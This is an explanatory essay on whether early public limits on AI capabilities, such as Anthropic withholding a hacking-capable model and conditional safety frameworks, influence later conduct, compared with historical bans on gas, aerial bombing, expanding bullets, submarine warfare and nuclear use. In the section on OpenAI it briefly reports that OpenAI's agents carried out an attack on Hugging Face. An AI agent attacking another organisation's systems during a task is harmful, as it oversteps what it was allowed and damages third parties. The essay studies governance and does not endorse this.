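# Do early declared limits on AI capabilities shape how they are later used?

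## What a declared limit is, and what would show that it lasted

A declared limit on an AI capability is a public statement by a government or a developer that it will not build, release or use that capability, or will do so only under stated conditions. On 7 April 2026, the US developer Anthropic declared one in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. By the company's account, the model beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others for defensive work.

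In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely. Does Anthropic's choice bind those actors in any sense, or even Anthropic itself once withholding a model becomes expensive? States have made similar promises about weapons for more than a century. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed to limits on projectiles dropped from balloons and on expanding bullets. AI developers began doing so much more recently. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), sixteen of them signed a common set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside a separate statement by 27 countries and the EU.

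### Norms, laws and taboos

One developer can declare a limit alone, but a norm has to be shared by a group. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a founding article in the study of how states come to share rules, defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Norms differ from other regularities in behaviour because people disapprove of those who break them. The article uses a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: "good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". For hacking models, that might be something like "responsible developers do not sell an expert hacker to anyone with a credit card". In April 2026 that was one company's policy. It would become a norm as other developers, and the governments and customers who judge them, came to expect it of one another. Because agreement comes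 in degrees, this need not happen on any particular day.

Law is a codified norm that a court or regulator can, at least in principle, enforce. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), from a Canadian think tank, describes the voluntary and flexible character of norms as both a strength and a weakness. They can apply where no statute yet does, but people who follow them have few tools against those who don't. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) identifies a similar trade-off for "red lines" (limits that admit no exceptions) that roboticists might set for themselves. Such lines would provide a weak legal basis for holding violators to account, but they would apply everywhere because they don't depend on any one country's legislature.

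A taboo is a prohibition so accepted that hardly anyone considers breaking it, whatever the advantage. Finnemore and Sikkink describe something close to this when they write of norms so deeply internalised that conforming to them provokes no reaction. This makes evidence of a taboo hard to find. While people still argue over a norm, they make speeches and offer justifications that a researcher can read. Once the norm is a taboo, they say less about it, but they would also say little if nobody had ever wanted the prohibited weapon.

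### Four kinds of limit

Promises about dangerous technology differ in what the promiser gives up. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make claims that outsiders can check, notes that regulation can target access to the underlying technology, development, production or use. For AI, it is more convenient to distinguish limits on development, on possession or release, and on use, as well as conditional limits.

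A limit on development goes furthest, because nobody can steal or misuse a system that does not exist. The purest example is a draft treaty, not in force anywhere, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its parties would neither develop nor try to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means". Anyone who accepts such a limit also gives up whatever good the system might have done, and must decide this before knowing what the system would be like.

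Limits on possession or release let the technology exist but restrict who holds it. The familiar example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer their weapons to anyone but keep their own. A developer that withholds a model similarly keeps it and can go on using it. A developer can also restrict one version of a model while releasing another more widely. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a successor to Mythos Preview, the restricted model and the more widely released Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work.

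Governments limit uses of AI more often than capabilities or outcomes, at least among the jurisdictions that researchers have counted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 90 prohibitions on uses of general-purpose AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, and about half name some means of detecting a breach. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the prohibitions on use, so the count is weak evidence about the typical country. These prohibitions are attractive because they can leave other uses of the same capability alone. A ban on attacking networks, for example, still allows people to use the same model to test networks for holes. But the model keeps the capability, so a government or company that changes its mind can immediately use it for the prohibited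 purpose.

The remaining kind of limit is conditional. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment calls these limits if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. The primer gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract that advice. It could store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could use to run it and remove its safeguards). The level of ability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold, and a company's published policy of such thresholds and responses is called a frontier safety framework.

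Conditional limits have a political advantage, which the Carnegie primer points out: people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same text. The drawback is that signing demands little at first. Until a model comes near the threshold, sincere and insincere signatories behave almost identically. Much also depends on what counts as near. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which volunteers try to build the weapon with the model's help, so developers use easier proxy tests and leave a margin for error. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its forthcoming Astra model because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capability. A promise to pause only after the capability was proven would have been much weaker.

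Real announcements mix these kinds, sometimes within a paragraph. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several limits, which Scripps News listed in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, a limit on development. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards improved, a conditional limit on release. And it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help research their successors, a limit on use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly applied the six weeks to the public release instead of the training, a difference that matters to anyone who later checks whether Anthropic kept its word.

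### How an early limit could reach later actors

The most direct effect is on whoever makes the promise. When a company or state commits itself in public, critics can judge it by that commitment, and its later leaders will damage their reputations if they fall short. Political scientists call this tying hands. It explains how a promise might bind the same actor in five years' time but not, by itself, why a rival would care.

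Amodei has a theory of how one company's practices influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. This is his own testimony, he has the most interest in its being true, and he gives no count of the practices that spread this way. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) challenges him on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a leader that sets an example of caution while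 racing also gives others reason to copy the racing.

An early limit could also work without anyone admiring it. Actors who all want some restraint still need to agree on where the line runs, and it is easier to accept a line that somebody has already drawn. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists clear lines among the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed. Later rules can also reuse the text of earlier ones. The Carnegie primer presents voluntary commitments as a way of testing and refining rules before regulators adopt them, and Amodei offers Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a law he would like Congress to pass. Wording can even carry over between very different technologies, as in the draft superintelligence treaty, which is modelled on both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a protocol on blinding laser weapons.

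Finally, a limit can stigmatize the capability itself, so that even those who never promised anything feel obliged to justify using it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which went on using land mines in South Korea. American officials kept explaining why they had to use them, which they would not have needed to do without a norm against mines.

The simplest way a declared limit can fail is that rivals ignore it. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid setting off a race. The delay did not hold back OpenAI, which released ChatGPT shortly afterwards, though Amodei said it hurt Anthropic commercially and shaped its culture.

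A limit can also remain on paper after the technology has changed so much that its wording no longer fits. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it matches the risk that motivated it. Others pointed out that "self-improvement" might cover any routine software optimisation, and that a line drawn too early could block useful work. A vague limit stays applicable for longer, but it makes it easier for a reluctant party to argue that it has complied.

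The maker can also take the limit back or let it lapse. A company can edit its own policy without another party's consent. Even treaties end. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues for arms control, acknowledges the recent expiry of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

### Four questions to put to any case

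It is easy to find a promise followed by restraint and conclude that the promise worked. Four questions make the conclusion harder to reach:

1. Did the promiser declare the limit before use was common?
2. Did actors who never made the promise comply with it?
3. Was compliance costly at the time?
4. Is there a rival explanation for the restraint?

A prohibition agreed before a weapon is in general use (an anticipatory ban) has no established users to dislodge. It also tends to be easy to accept, since few people yet know what they are giving up. So the earlier a limit is declared, the less it usually proves that people kept to it for the first few years. Whether they keep to it becomes informative once the capability turns out to be useful.

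Cost is hard to measure. Amodei described his company's November 2026 measures as costly, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports his reasoning that six weeks is a lot when only a few months separate the leading American developers. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a delay can hurt a firm's technical position while pleasing its investors. Still, if markets reward a pause, the pause is weaker evidence of the promise's force. The same caution applies to restricted release, since a developer can charge the customers it lets in. Anthropic set a price for its partners' use of Mythos Preview from the start.

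The most telling evidence is the behaviour of actors who promised nothing, because those who promised may have been inclined to comply anyway (the selection effect). But non-promisers can hold back for many reasons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that states outside an agreement would stay away from harmful AI development only if they were sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked. The norm could plausibly have persuaded only the cautious states, and even they might have been cautious without ever having heard of it.

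OpenAI's conduct after April 2026 has several possible explanations. In September it limited access to Astra's advanced hacking features, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that in November it released a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted security customers. These restrictions closely resemble Anthropic's approach, which OpenAI may have been following. It may also have been keeping its own promise, since it had a framework with a "critical" level years before Mythos Preview. Forlini also connects OpenAI's caution to the attack its agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and such an incident would give a developer reason to be careful regardless of what its competitors did. The resemblance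 alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. It would help to know what OpenAI's staff cited when they argued for the restriction, or what a developer with no framework and no such incident did in the same months.

### Words and conduct

A limit influences words when later actors adopt its terms. They sign similar texts, borrow its definitions for legislation, and justify violations by its standards. It influences conduct when someone decides not to build, release or use something they otherwise would have. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it might explain, partly because a norm cannot explain restraint if that same restraint is the proof that the norm exists.

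Endorsing a limit and complying with it do not always go together. The American officials who defended their land mines in Korea had adopted the language of the norm but kept the mines. CIGI describes governments that go further, adopting a norm for the reputation it brings and changing nothing ("norm signalling"), or interpreting it so broadly that it permits whatever they were already doing. A state or a company may also quietly comply with a rule it has refused to sign, perhaps to keep the option of breaking it later. Someone who counts signatures will overrate those that endorse a norm without following it and miss those that comply without signing. The available evidence has the same bias, because statements and statutes are archived, while a decision not to build something often leaves no public record.

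## Weapons banned before they were used: 1899 to 1945

On 29 July 1899, delegates to the First Hague Peace Conference adopted three short declarations on gas shells, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. The declarations have nearly identical legal clauses and largely the same signatories, but the weapons they covered were later used to very different extents. By 1945, air forces had burned down whole cities, while armies had mostly avoided expanding bullets in wars with one another. Armies used gas on an enormous scale in the First World War, but hardly at all on the battlefields of Europe in the Second.

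### What the powers agreed at The Hague

The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* committed the parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The conference's *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* did the same for bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard casing leaves part of the core exposed. The conference's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* of projectiles from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", but its main weakness was that it lasted only five years.

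A party could withdraw on a year's notice, but it might not need to. The declarations applied only in a war between parties, and they stopped binding any of them once a non-party joined either side. They also left a party free to use the same weapons on peoples whose governments had taken no part in the negotiations. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald read these clauses as marking out a club of "civilised" states that owed one another restraint.

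Only the gas declaration was strictly an anticipatory ban, since nobody had yet developed a gas shell. Armies had already used balloons on a small scale, and British troops in India carried expanding (dum-dum) bullets.

Germany, France, Italy and Russia ratified the gas declaration in September 1900 and Japan a month later, according to the entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States never joined. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no sense in banning gas while navies could still drown hundreds of men with a torpedo. Britain did not join the declarations on gas and bullets until 30 August 1907, when its minister at The Hague sent the notes of accession that the UK Foreign Office (1907) later published.

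### Bombing from the air

The balloon declaration expired on 4 September 1905, the day before Russia and Japan made peace. Both countries were parties to it, and their war was the only major one in which it had applied. Neither side bombed the other from the air, but neither had an aircraft that could have done so effectively.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were improving quickly. An introductory note reproduced on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal reference site, links this progress to the great powers' new reluctance to give them up. Britain and the United States ratified a renewal of the ban, but the Dutch government's treaty database does not list France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia even as signatories, though all five had ratified the original. So most of the governments that had accepted the limit when they gave up nothing by doing so declined to renew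 it once they could see what they would lose.

*International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (UK Foreign Office, 1910) contains the renewed text, which was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. This has made no practical difference, because five great powers were outside the declaration and almost any large war would include a non-party, which would release everyone else from the ban.

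Italian airmen dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed English towns from January 1915. A commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1922 and 1923, but governments never turned them into a treaty. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany each agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May. Britain started bombing industry in the Ruhr the day after the Rotterdam raid, and from February 1942 its bomber crews had orders to target the morale of German civilians.

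American firebombing destroyed much of Tokyo several months before the atomic attacks. Price and Tannenwald describe Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of that strategy and say planners were unaware that they had crossed any irreversible threshold. The United States was a party to the 1907 declaration when it dropped both bombs, but the declaration did not apply because Japan had never joined.

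Little of the 1899 limit remained, even in the language of these later arguments. Its signatories had renounced a method of attack altogether, whereas Roosevelt and the jurists assumed the method would be used and tried to protect certain targets from it.

### Expanding bullets

The bullet declaration has the best record of the three. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) say that states widely adhered to it and that it became customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. They knew of alleged violations but no proven ones. The United States never ratified the declaration, but in both world wars it generally issued its infantry fully jacketed bullets, as the parties to it did.

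Armies gave up little by complying, which makes the ban's apparent success, even with non-parties, less impressive. European armies were already adopting jacketed bullets for their new rifles, and these put enemy soldiers out of action well enough. Britain had wanted stronger bullets mainly for use against people in its colonies, where the declaration rarely applied. British correspondence suggests that the government also hoped to keep such bullets available for a European war, which would make its accession in 1907 a larger concession. Coupland and Loye add that because the ban depends on how a bullet is built, an army can follow the wording and still inflict the very large wounds the ban was supposed to prevent.

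### Gas from Ypres to Geneva

The wording of the gas declaration caused trouble much sooner. In January 1915, at Bolimów in Poland, German guns fired shells containing both tear gas and explosive, so one could argue that spreading gas was not their "sole object". On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. According to *How this World War I battle changed the way we think* (The Week, 2014), German lawyers and generals had debated the legality of this beforehand and found a loophole, since a cylinder is not a projectile.

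The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the 1899 ban was "evaded or violated". Which word fits depends on how literally one reads the ban. The exit clauses did not help Germany, because every major power at war in April 1915 was a party, and the first great power outside the declaration to join the war, the United States, did not enter until 1917. Germany therefore relied on the loophole and, as Price and Tannenwald report, on the moral argument that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos in September 1915. Gas shells followed, and *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* (History News Network) attributes their use to all the belligerents.

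So the ban failed its first serious test within nine months of the war's outbreak. Yet after the war, the victors used the Treaty of Versailles to forbid Germany to make or import poison gas, on the grounds that its use was already prohibited. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and proposed a complete ban on its use. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates agreed because they thought they were merely repeating existing law and because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty containing the ban never came into force because France disliked its rules on submarines and did not ratify it.

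Its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol prohibits the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases however an army delivers them, which closed the cylinder loophole. It also extended the ban to bacteriological weapons (ICRC, *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*), but did not prohibit making or storing gas. For Britain, France, the Soviet Union and several others, it amounted to a promise not to use gas first, because their reservations made it binding only towards other parties and released them from it towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did.

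In the US Senate, opponents of the Protocol disputed the idea that gas was especially cruel. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would force American troops to blow up or bayonet enemies they could have blinded for an hour. The American Legion, a veterans' group with many members who had faced gas, called it one of the most humane weapons of war. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

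### Ethiopia and the Second World War

Ethiopia joined the 1899 gas declaration on 9 August 1935, eight weeks before Italy invaded. Italy had been a party since 1900, and by the end of 1935 both countries were also parties to the Geneva Protocol. From that December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and villagers who had no masks. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion, and it lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won.

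This plainly broke two promises, and hardly anyone punished Italy for it. Price and Tannenwald still see a change since 1915 in how the offender argued. Italy said that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation, not that gas was humane, which implies that civilised nations do not gas each other. In an interview on BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price goes further and suggests that states which used gas but would not admit it helped to mark the practice as aberrant. The point is clever, but a theory that counts both violations and restraint as support deserves caution.

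Some observers expected gas to be routine in the next European war. When war came, Britain and Germany assured each other that they would observe the Geneva Protocol, and neither used gas in battle against the other, though both had large stocks. Meanwhile, the Nazi state murdered people with gas in its camps. In China, Japan repeatedly used gas against troops who could not retaliate with it. Japan had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, but both countries were parties to the declaration of 1899.

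### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules make a useful comparison because governments wrote them after submarines had proved effective. German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917, largely by sinking merchant ships without warning. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was nearby.

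Most of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so the same governments restated the submarine rules word for word in a separate protocol with no end date. Germany joined within weeks. On paper this was a stronger limit than the one on gas, because it defined the permitted conduct closely and all the leading naval powers had accepted it.

But it required submarine crews to give up their main advantage. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was slow and thinly protected, and a merchant ship might have a gun or a radio to call for help. Submarines also had no room for the people they were supposed to rescue. On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, against its orders. Germany then loosened those orders step by step, and by August 1940 it was sinking ships on sight in a wide zone around Britain.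 The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. They did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain had ordered ships sunk on sight in the Skagerrak in May 1940 and Admiral Nimitz had testified that American submarines waged unrestricted warfare in the Pacific. The protocol remained law, but no side was in a position to enforce it.

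### Did the broken promise on gas matter?

The table puts to these cases the four questions about timing, non-parties, cost and rival explanations.

| Limit | Declared before use was common? | Did outsiders comply? | Was compliance costly? | Rival explanation for any restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Yes | No | Not while it applied | Aircraft were not yet capable |
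| Expanding bullets, 1899 | No | Largely, in the American case | Little, between regular armies | Jacketed bullets worked well enough |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Yes | No real test before 1915 | Not until the trench deadlock, when parties broke it | Nobody had a usable gas shell |
| All gas, 1925 | No | The United States did; Japan did not | Possibly high in the Pacific, disputed in Europe | Fear of retaliation, unreadiness, military culture |
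| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | No | Few naval powers were outside it | Very | Some navies had other plans for their submarines |

Declaring the limits early did not make them hold. Parties abandoned one when it expired and broke the other in its first great war. The case for their influence therefore depends on gas after 1918, and Richard Price has made it most fully. He calls his method a genealogy, a term from Nietzsche and Foucault for tracing how a moral category formed through accidents and struggles over power. The method is useful here because the properties of gas do not easily explain its special status. Artillery killed far more people in the First World War, and soldiers disagreed in their memoirs about whether gas was worse.

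According to Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, the delegates at The Hague in 1899 thought they were conceding little when they banned gas weapons. They wanted some agreements to show for the conference, and gas weapons were easy to ban because nobody had them yet. The ban put gas in a separate legal category. People condemned the use of rifles or high-explosive shells against civilians or the wounded, but they argued about any use of gas, even against soldiers. After the First World War, negotiators at Versailles, Washington and Geneva could present each new ban as a reaffirmation of the last. Price and Tannenwald think the negotiators would probably not have reached agreement without the Hague text as a precedent.

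They also attribute much to chance. American and British chemical companies, hoping for tariffs, and chemical warfare departments, hoping to survive peacetime budgets, spread wild stories about what gas would do to cities in the next war. These stories frightened people into demanding a ban. And since armies had seldom gassed civilians, the public never got used to gas as it did to bombing. On this account, the 1899 declaration was one of several causes, and it mattered because of events that nobody at The Hague could have planned.

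The claim about what would have happened without the declaration is the hardest to check. The 1899 conference also adopted general regulations for war on land, which prohibited poison. The introductory note to *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* on lagen.nu treats the gas declaration as an application of older customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. If so, Hughes could have reaffirmed those older rules in 1922 even if nobody had mentioned gas shells in 1899. His case would have been weaker without a declaration that explicitly named gas, but the centuries-old aversion to poison might have had much of the same effect.

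Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for restraint in the use of gas during the Second World War, and the pattern of use fits it well. Italy and Japan both used gas on opponents who could not retaliate in kind, while Britain and Germany, which could, held back. Price accepts that fear of Allied reprisals largely restrained Hitler, but argues that retaliation cannot explain every case. Neither side gassed the other in the Spanish Civil War. In the Pacific, American troops took heavy losses clearing Japanese soldiers out of caves, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt judged gas the most promising weapon for the job. Price and Tannenwald maintain that the United States did not have to fear retaliation there, yet it did not use gas. Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas may have been decisive, and Price wonders whether Truman would have kept refusing to use it through another year or two of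 island fighting.

A further reply is that fear of retaliation also needs explaining. Price and Tannenwald ask why governments feared gas attacks more than incendiary raids or the sinking of civilian shipping. The history of bombing supports them. In September 1939, Britain and Germany could bomb each other's cities and had exchanged conditional promises not to, much as they had with gas, but the promises about bombing collapsed within a year. Mutual vulnerability cannot have been enough by itself to prevent the use of gas, since it did not prevent the bombing of cities.

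Armies were also unready for large-scale gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald count this among the three causes on which historians broadly agree, along with mutual warnings and a general abhorrence that the Protocol reinforced. They argue that the ban was partly responsible for the unreadiness, because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon between the wars. Officers planning their careers and ministries planning their budgets had reason to avoid a weapon that the government might never permit.

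In *Which norms matter*, Legro (1997) compared the interwar prohibitions on submarine attacks against merchant ships, bombing civilians and using gas. He rated the strength of each rule by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. He then set these ratings against the organisational culture of each country's armed services, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. Culture predicted more accurately than rule strength which services would keep to which rules. The German navy had come to see submarines as commerce raiders, and it soon broke a clear and recent promise not to use them that way. The British navy still thought mainly in terms of battle fleets and was slower to break the rule. Britain's air force had built its identity around strategic bombing, while neither the British nor the German army saw gas as part of its way of war.

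This is a serious problem for judging a limit by its text and signatories, because the submarine rules would have scored well on both. Legro's explanation does not fit the United States well, since its submariners had trained chiefly to attack warships but went after merchant ships from the first day. His explanation is also compatible with Price's. If a ban discourages an army from building units, doctrine and careers around a weapon, the culture that Legro measures in 1939 may partly reflect the bans of 1899 and 1925. But the submarine rules should then have had the same effect on navies, and they did not. The most likely reason is that submarines had nearly won a war and gas had not. A ban could be enough to decide the matter for an army that already had doubts about gas, but the German navy had few doubts about its submarines.

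An exchange from 1944 shows how hard it is to separate these causes, even in a single decision. That July, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany. He dismissed the moral objection, saying that people had thought bombing open cities was forbidden in the last war and now everybody did it. The chiefs advised against gas on practical grounds, including likely German retaliation against British cities. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not make headway against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

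## Nuclear, biological, genetic and laser restraint: 1945 to the 2010s

No government had made a public promise about atomic bombs before the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Hardly anyone outside the project that built them had known they existed. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so restraint can develop without an early public promise. People did declare limits on biological weapons, genetic engineering and blinding lasers, but at very different stages of each technology's development and with very different amounts to lose.

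### A nuclear taboo, or only a tradition?

In the 1950s, American officials expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept its use as soon as people could get one. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald (2005) argues that a taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons developed instead. By "taboo" she means the belief that first use is wrong, not the record of non-use that this belief is meant to help explain.

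Tannenwald acknowledges that the taboo is odd, because nuclear states may own the weapons and openly prepare to use them. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The World Court advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty that bans the weapons outright came into force in 2021, with no nuclear-armed states among its parties.

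*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) lists cases in which states did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. Deterrence, the usual explanation for non-use, does not cover these cases. The United States had a monopoly at first and then a huge lead, but it did not use the bomb in Korea or in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional explosives equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Korea and Vietnam are weaker evidence, because North Korea and North Vietnam had Soviet backing and American leaders worried about a wider war. Argentina had no nuclear patron, though, and it attacked a nuclear power apparently without expecting a nuclear reply.

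Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation of this restraint, but she does not claim that it explains most of the restraint. In her view, it made nuclear use less likely by directly discouraging leaders from ordering a strike and by putting nuclear arms in a category of "weapons of mass destruction" that civilised states do not use, much as the Hague declaration had set gas apart. But by drawing attention to one kind of weapon, the taboo could also make heavy killing with other kinds seem more acceptable.

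The nuclear taboo's history is unusual because the leading nuclear power, the United States, opposed it. The United States wanted to keep the right to rely on its bombs and resisted attempts to ban their use. Peace movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for a ban anyway, and Tannenwald finds that a tentative taboo was forming before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. People had to defend the line between nuclear and conventional weapons repeatedly as engineers built smaller nuclear weapons that blurred it, which counts against the explanation that the line was simply the easiest one for everyone to recognise.

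T. V. Paul, another political scientist, accepts much of this history but thinks the word "taboo" is too strong. He argues in *Taboo or tradition* (2010) that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states publish strategies for using their weapons and have considered using them in many crises. The memoirs of Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the 1991 Gulf War, support this argument. Powell wrote that he ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops at the defence secretary's request. The results unnerved him, partly because damaging one division would take so many weapons, and he had the study destroyed.

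Paul's alternative is a "tradition of non-use", which he set out at length in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Leaders saw what the bomb did and expected that using it would ruin their country's reputation, so they deterred themselves. As more of them held back, restraint became the expected course. Paul gives this tradition only part of the credit for the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states. He also thinks governments could abandon it if circumstances were pressing enough, and he worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

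The two accounts are difficult to tell apart while leaders refrain from using the bomb. The main difference is that a tradition should weaken when using the bomb would bring a large advantage, whereas a taboo should not.

### What Americans say they would approve

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the American public's willingness to use nuclear weapons, though not that of presidents. It asked respondents to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 45%, about half did. The paper concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons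 and cares mostly about what they would achieve.

The reasons people gave complicate this slightly. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), most of those who stayed with conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent and did not object on moral grounds. People don't talk about a taboo this way, but someone who fears a precedent must think there is a rule worth preserving.

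Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario much closer to the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read that Iran had started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members, and that invading would kill another 20,000. The president could instead bomb the Iranian city of Mashhad. Depending on their group, respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

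The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 55.6% of respondents preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the invasion, and slightly under half preferred the larger one. About 60% said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president went ahead with it, regardless of their own preference. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that it was politically very significant that approval did not drop at 2 million deaths (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

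Another version offered peace terms that would let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a religious figure without political power. In War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Christopher Preble reports that 41.1% of respondents accepted the terms, while 40.3% still chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. He suspects that the second group wanted revenge, since they rejected a way to save the American soldiers without a nuclear strike.

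Americans' approval of Truman's decision to carry out the atomic bombings fell from 85% in August 1945 to under half by 2015, according to Stanford News (2017). The Iran results suggest that people can regret an old decision and still make it again when their own soldiers are at risk, so the decline may not reflect a growing taboo.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, reran the Iran scenario in 2024 with 2,957 Americans and varied how many American soldiers would die in the invasion. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the scenario mentioned no American deaths to 50% when it mentioned 40,000. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even to save 100 soldiers, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike.

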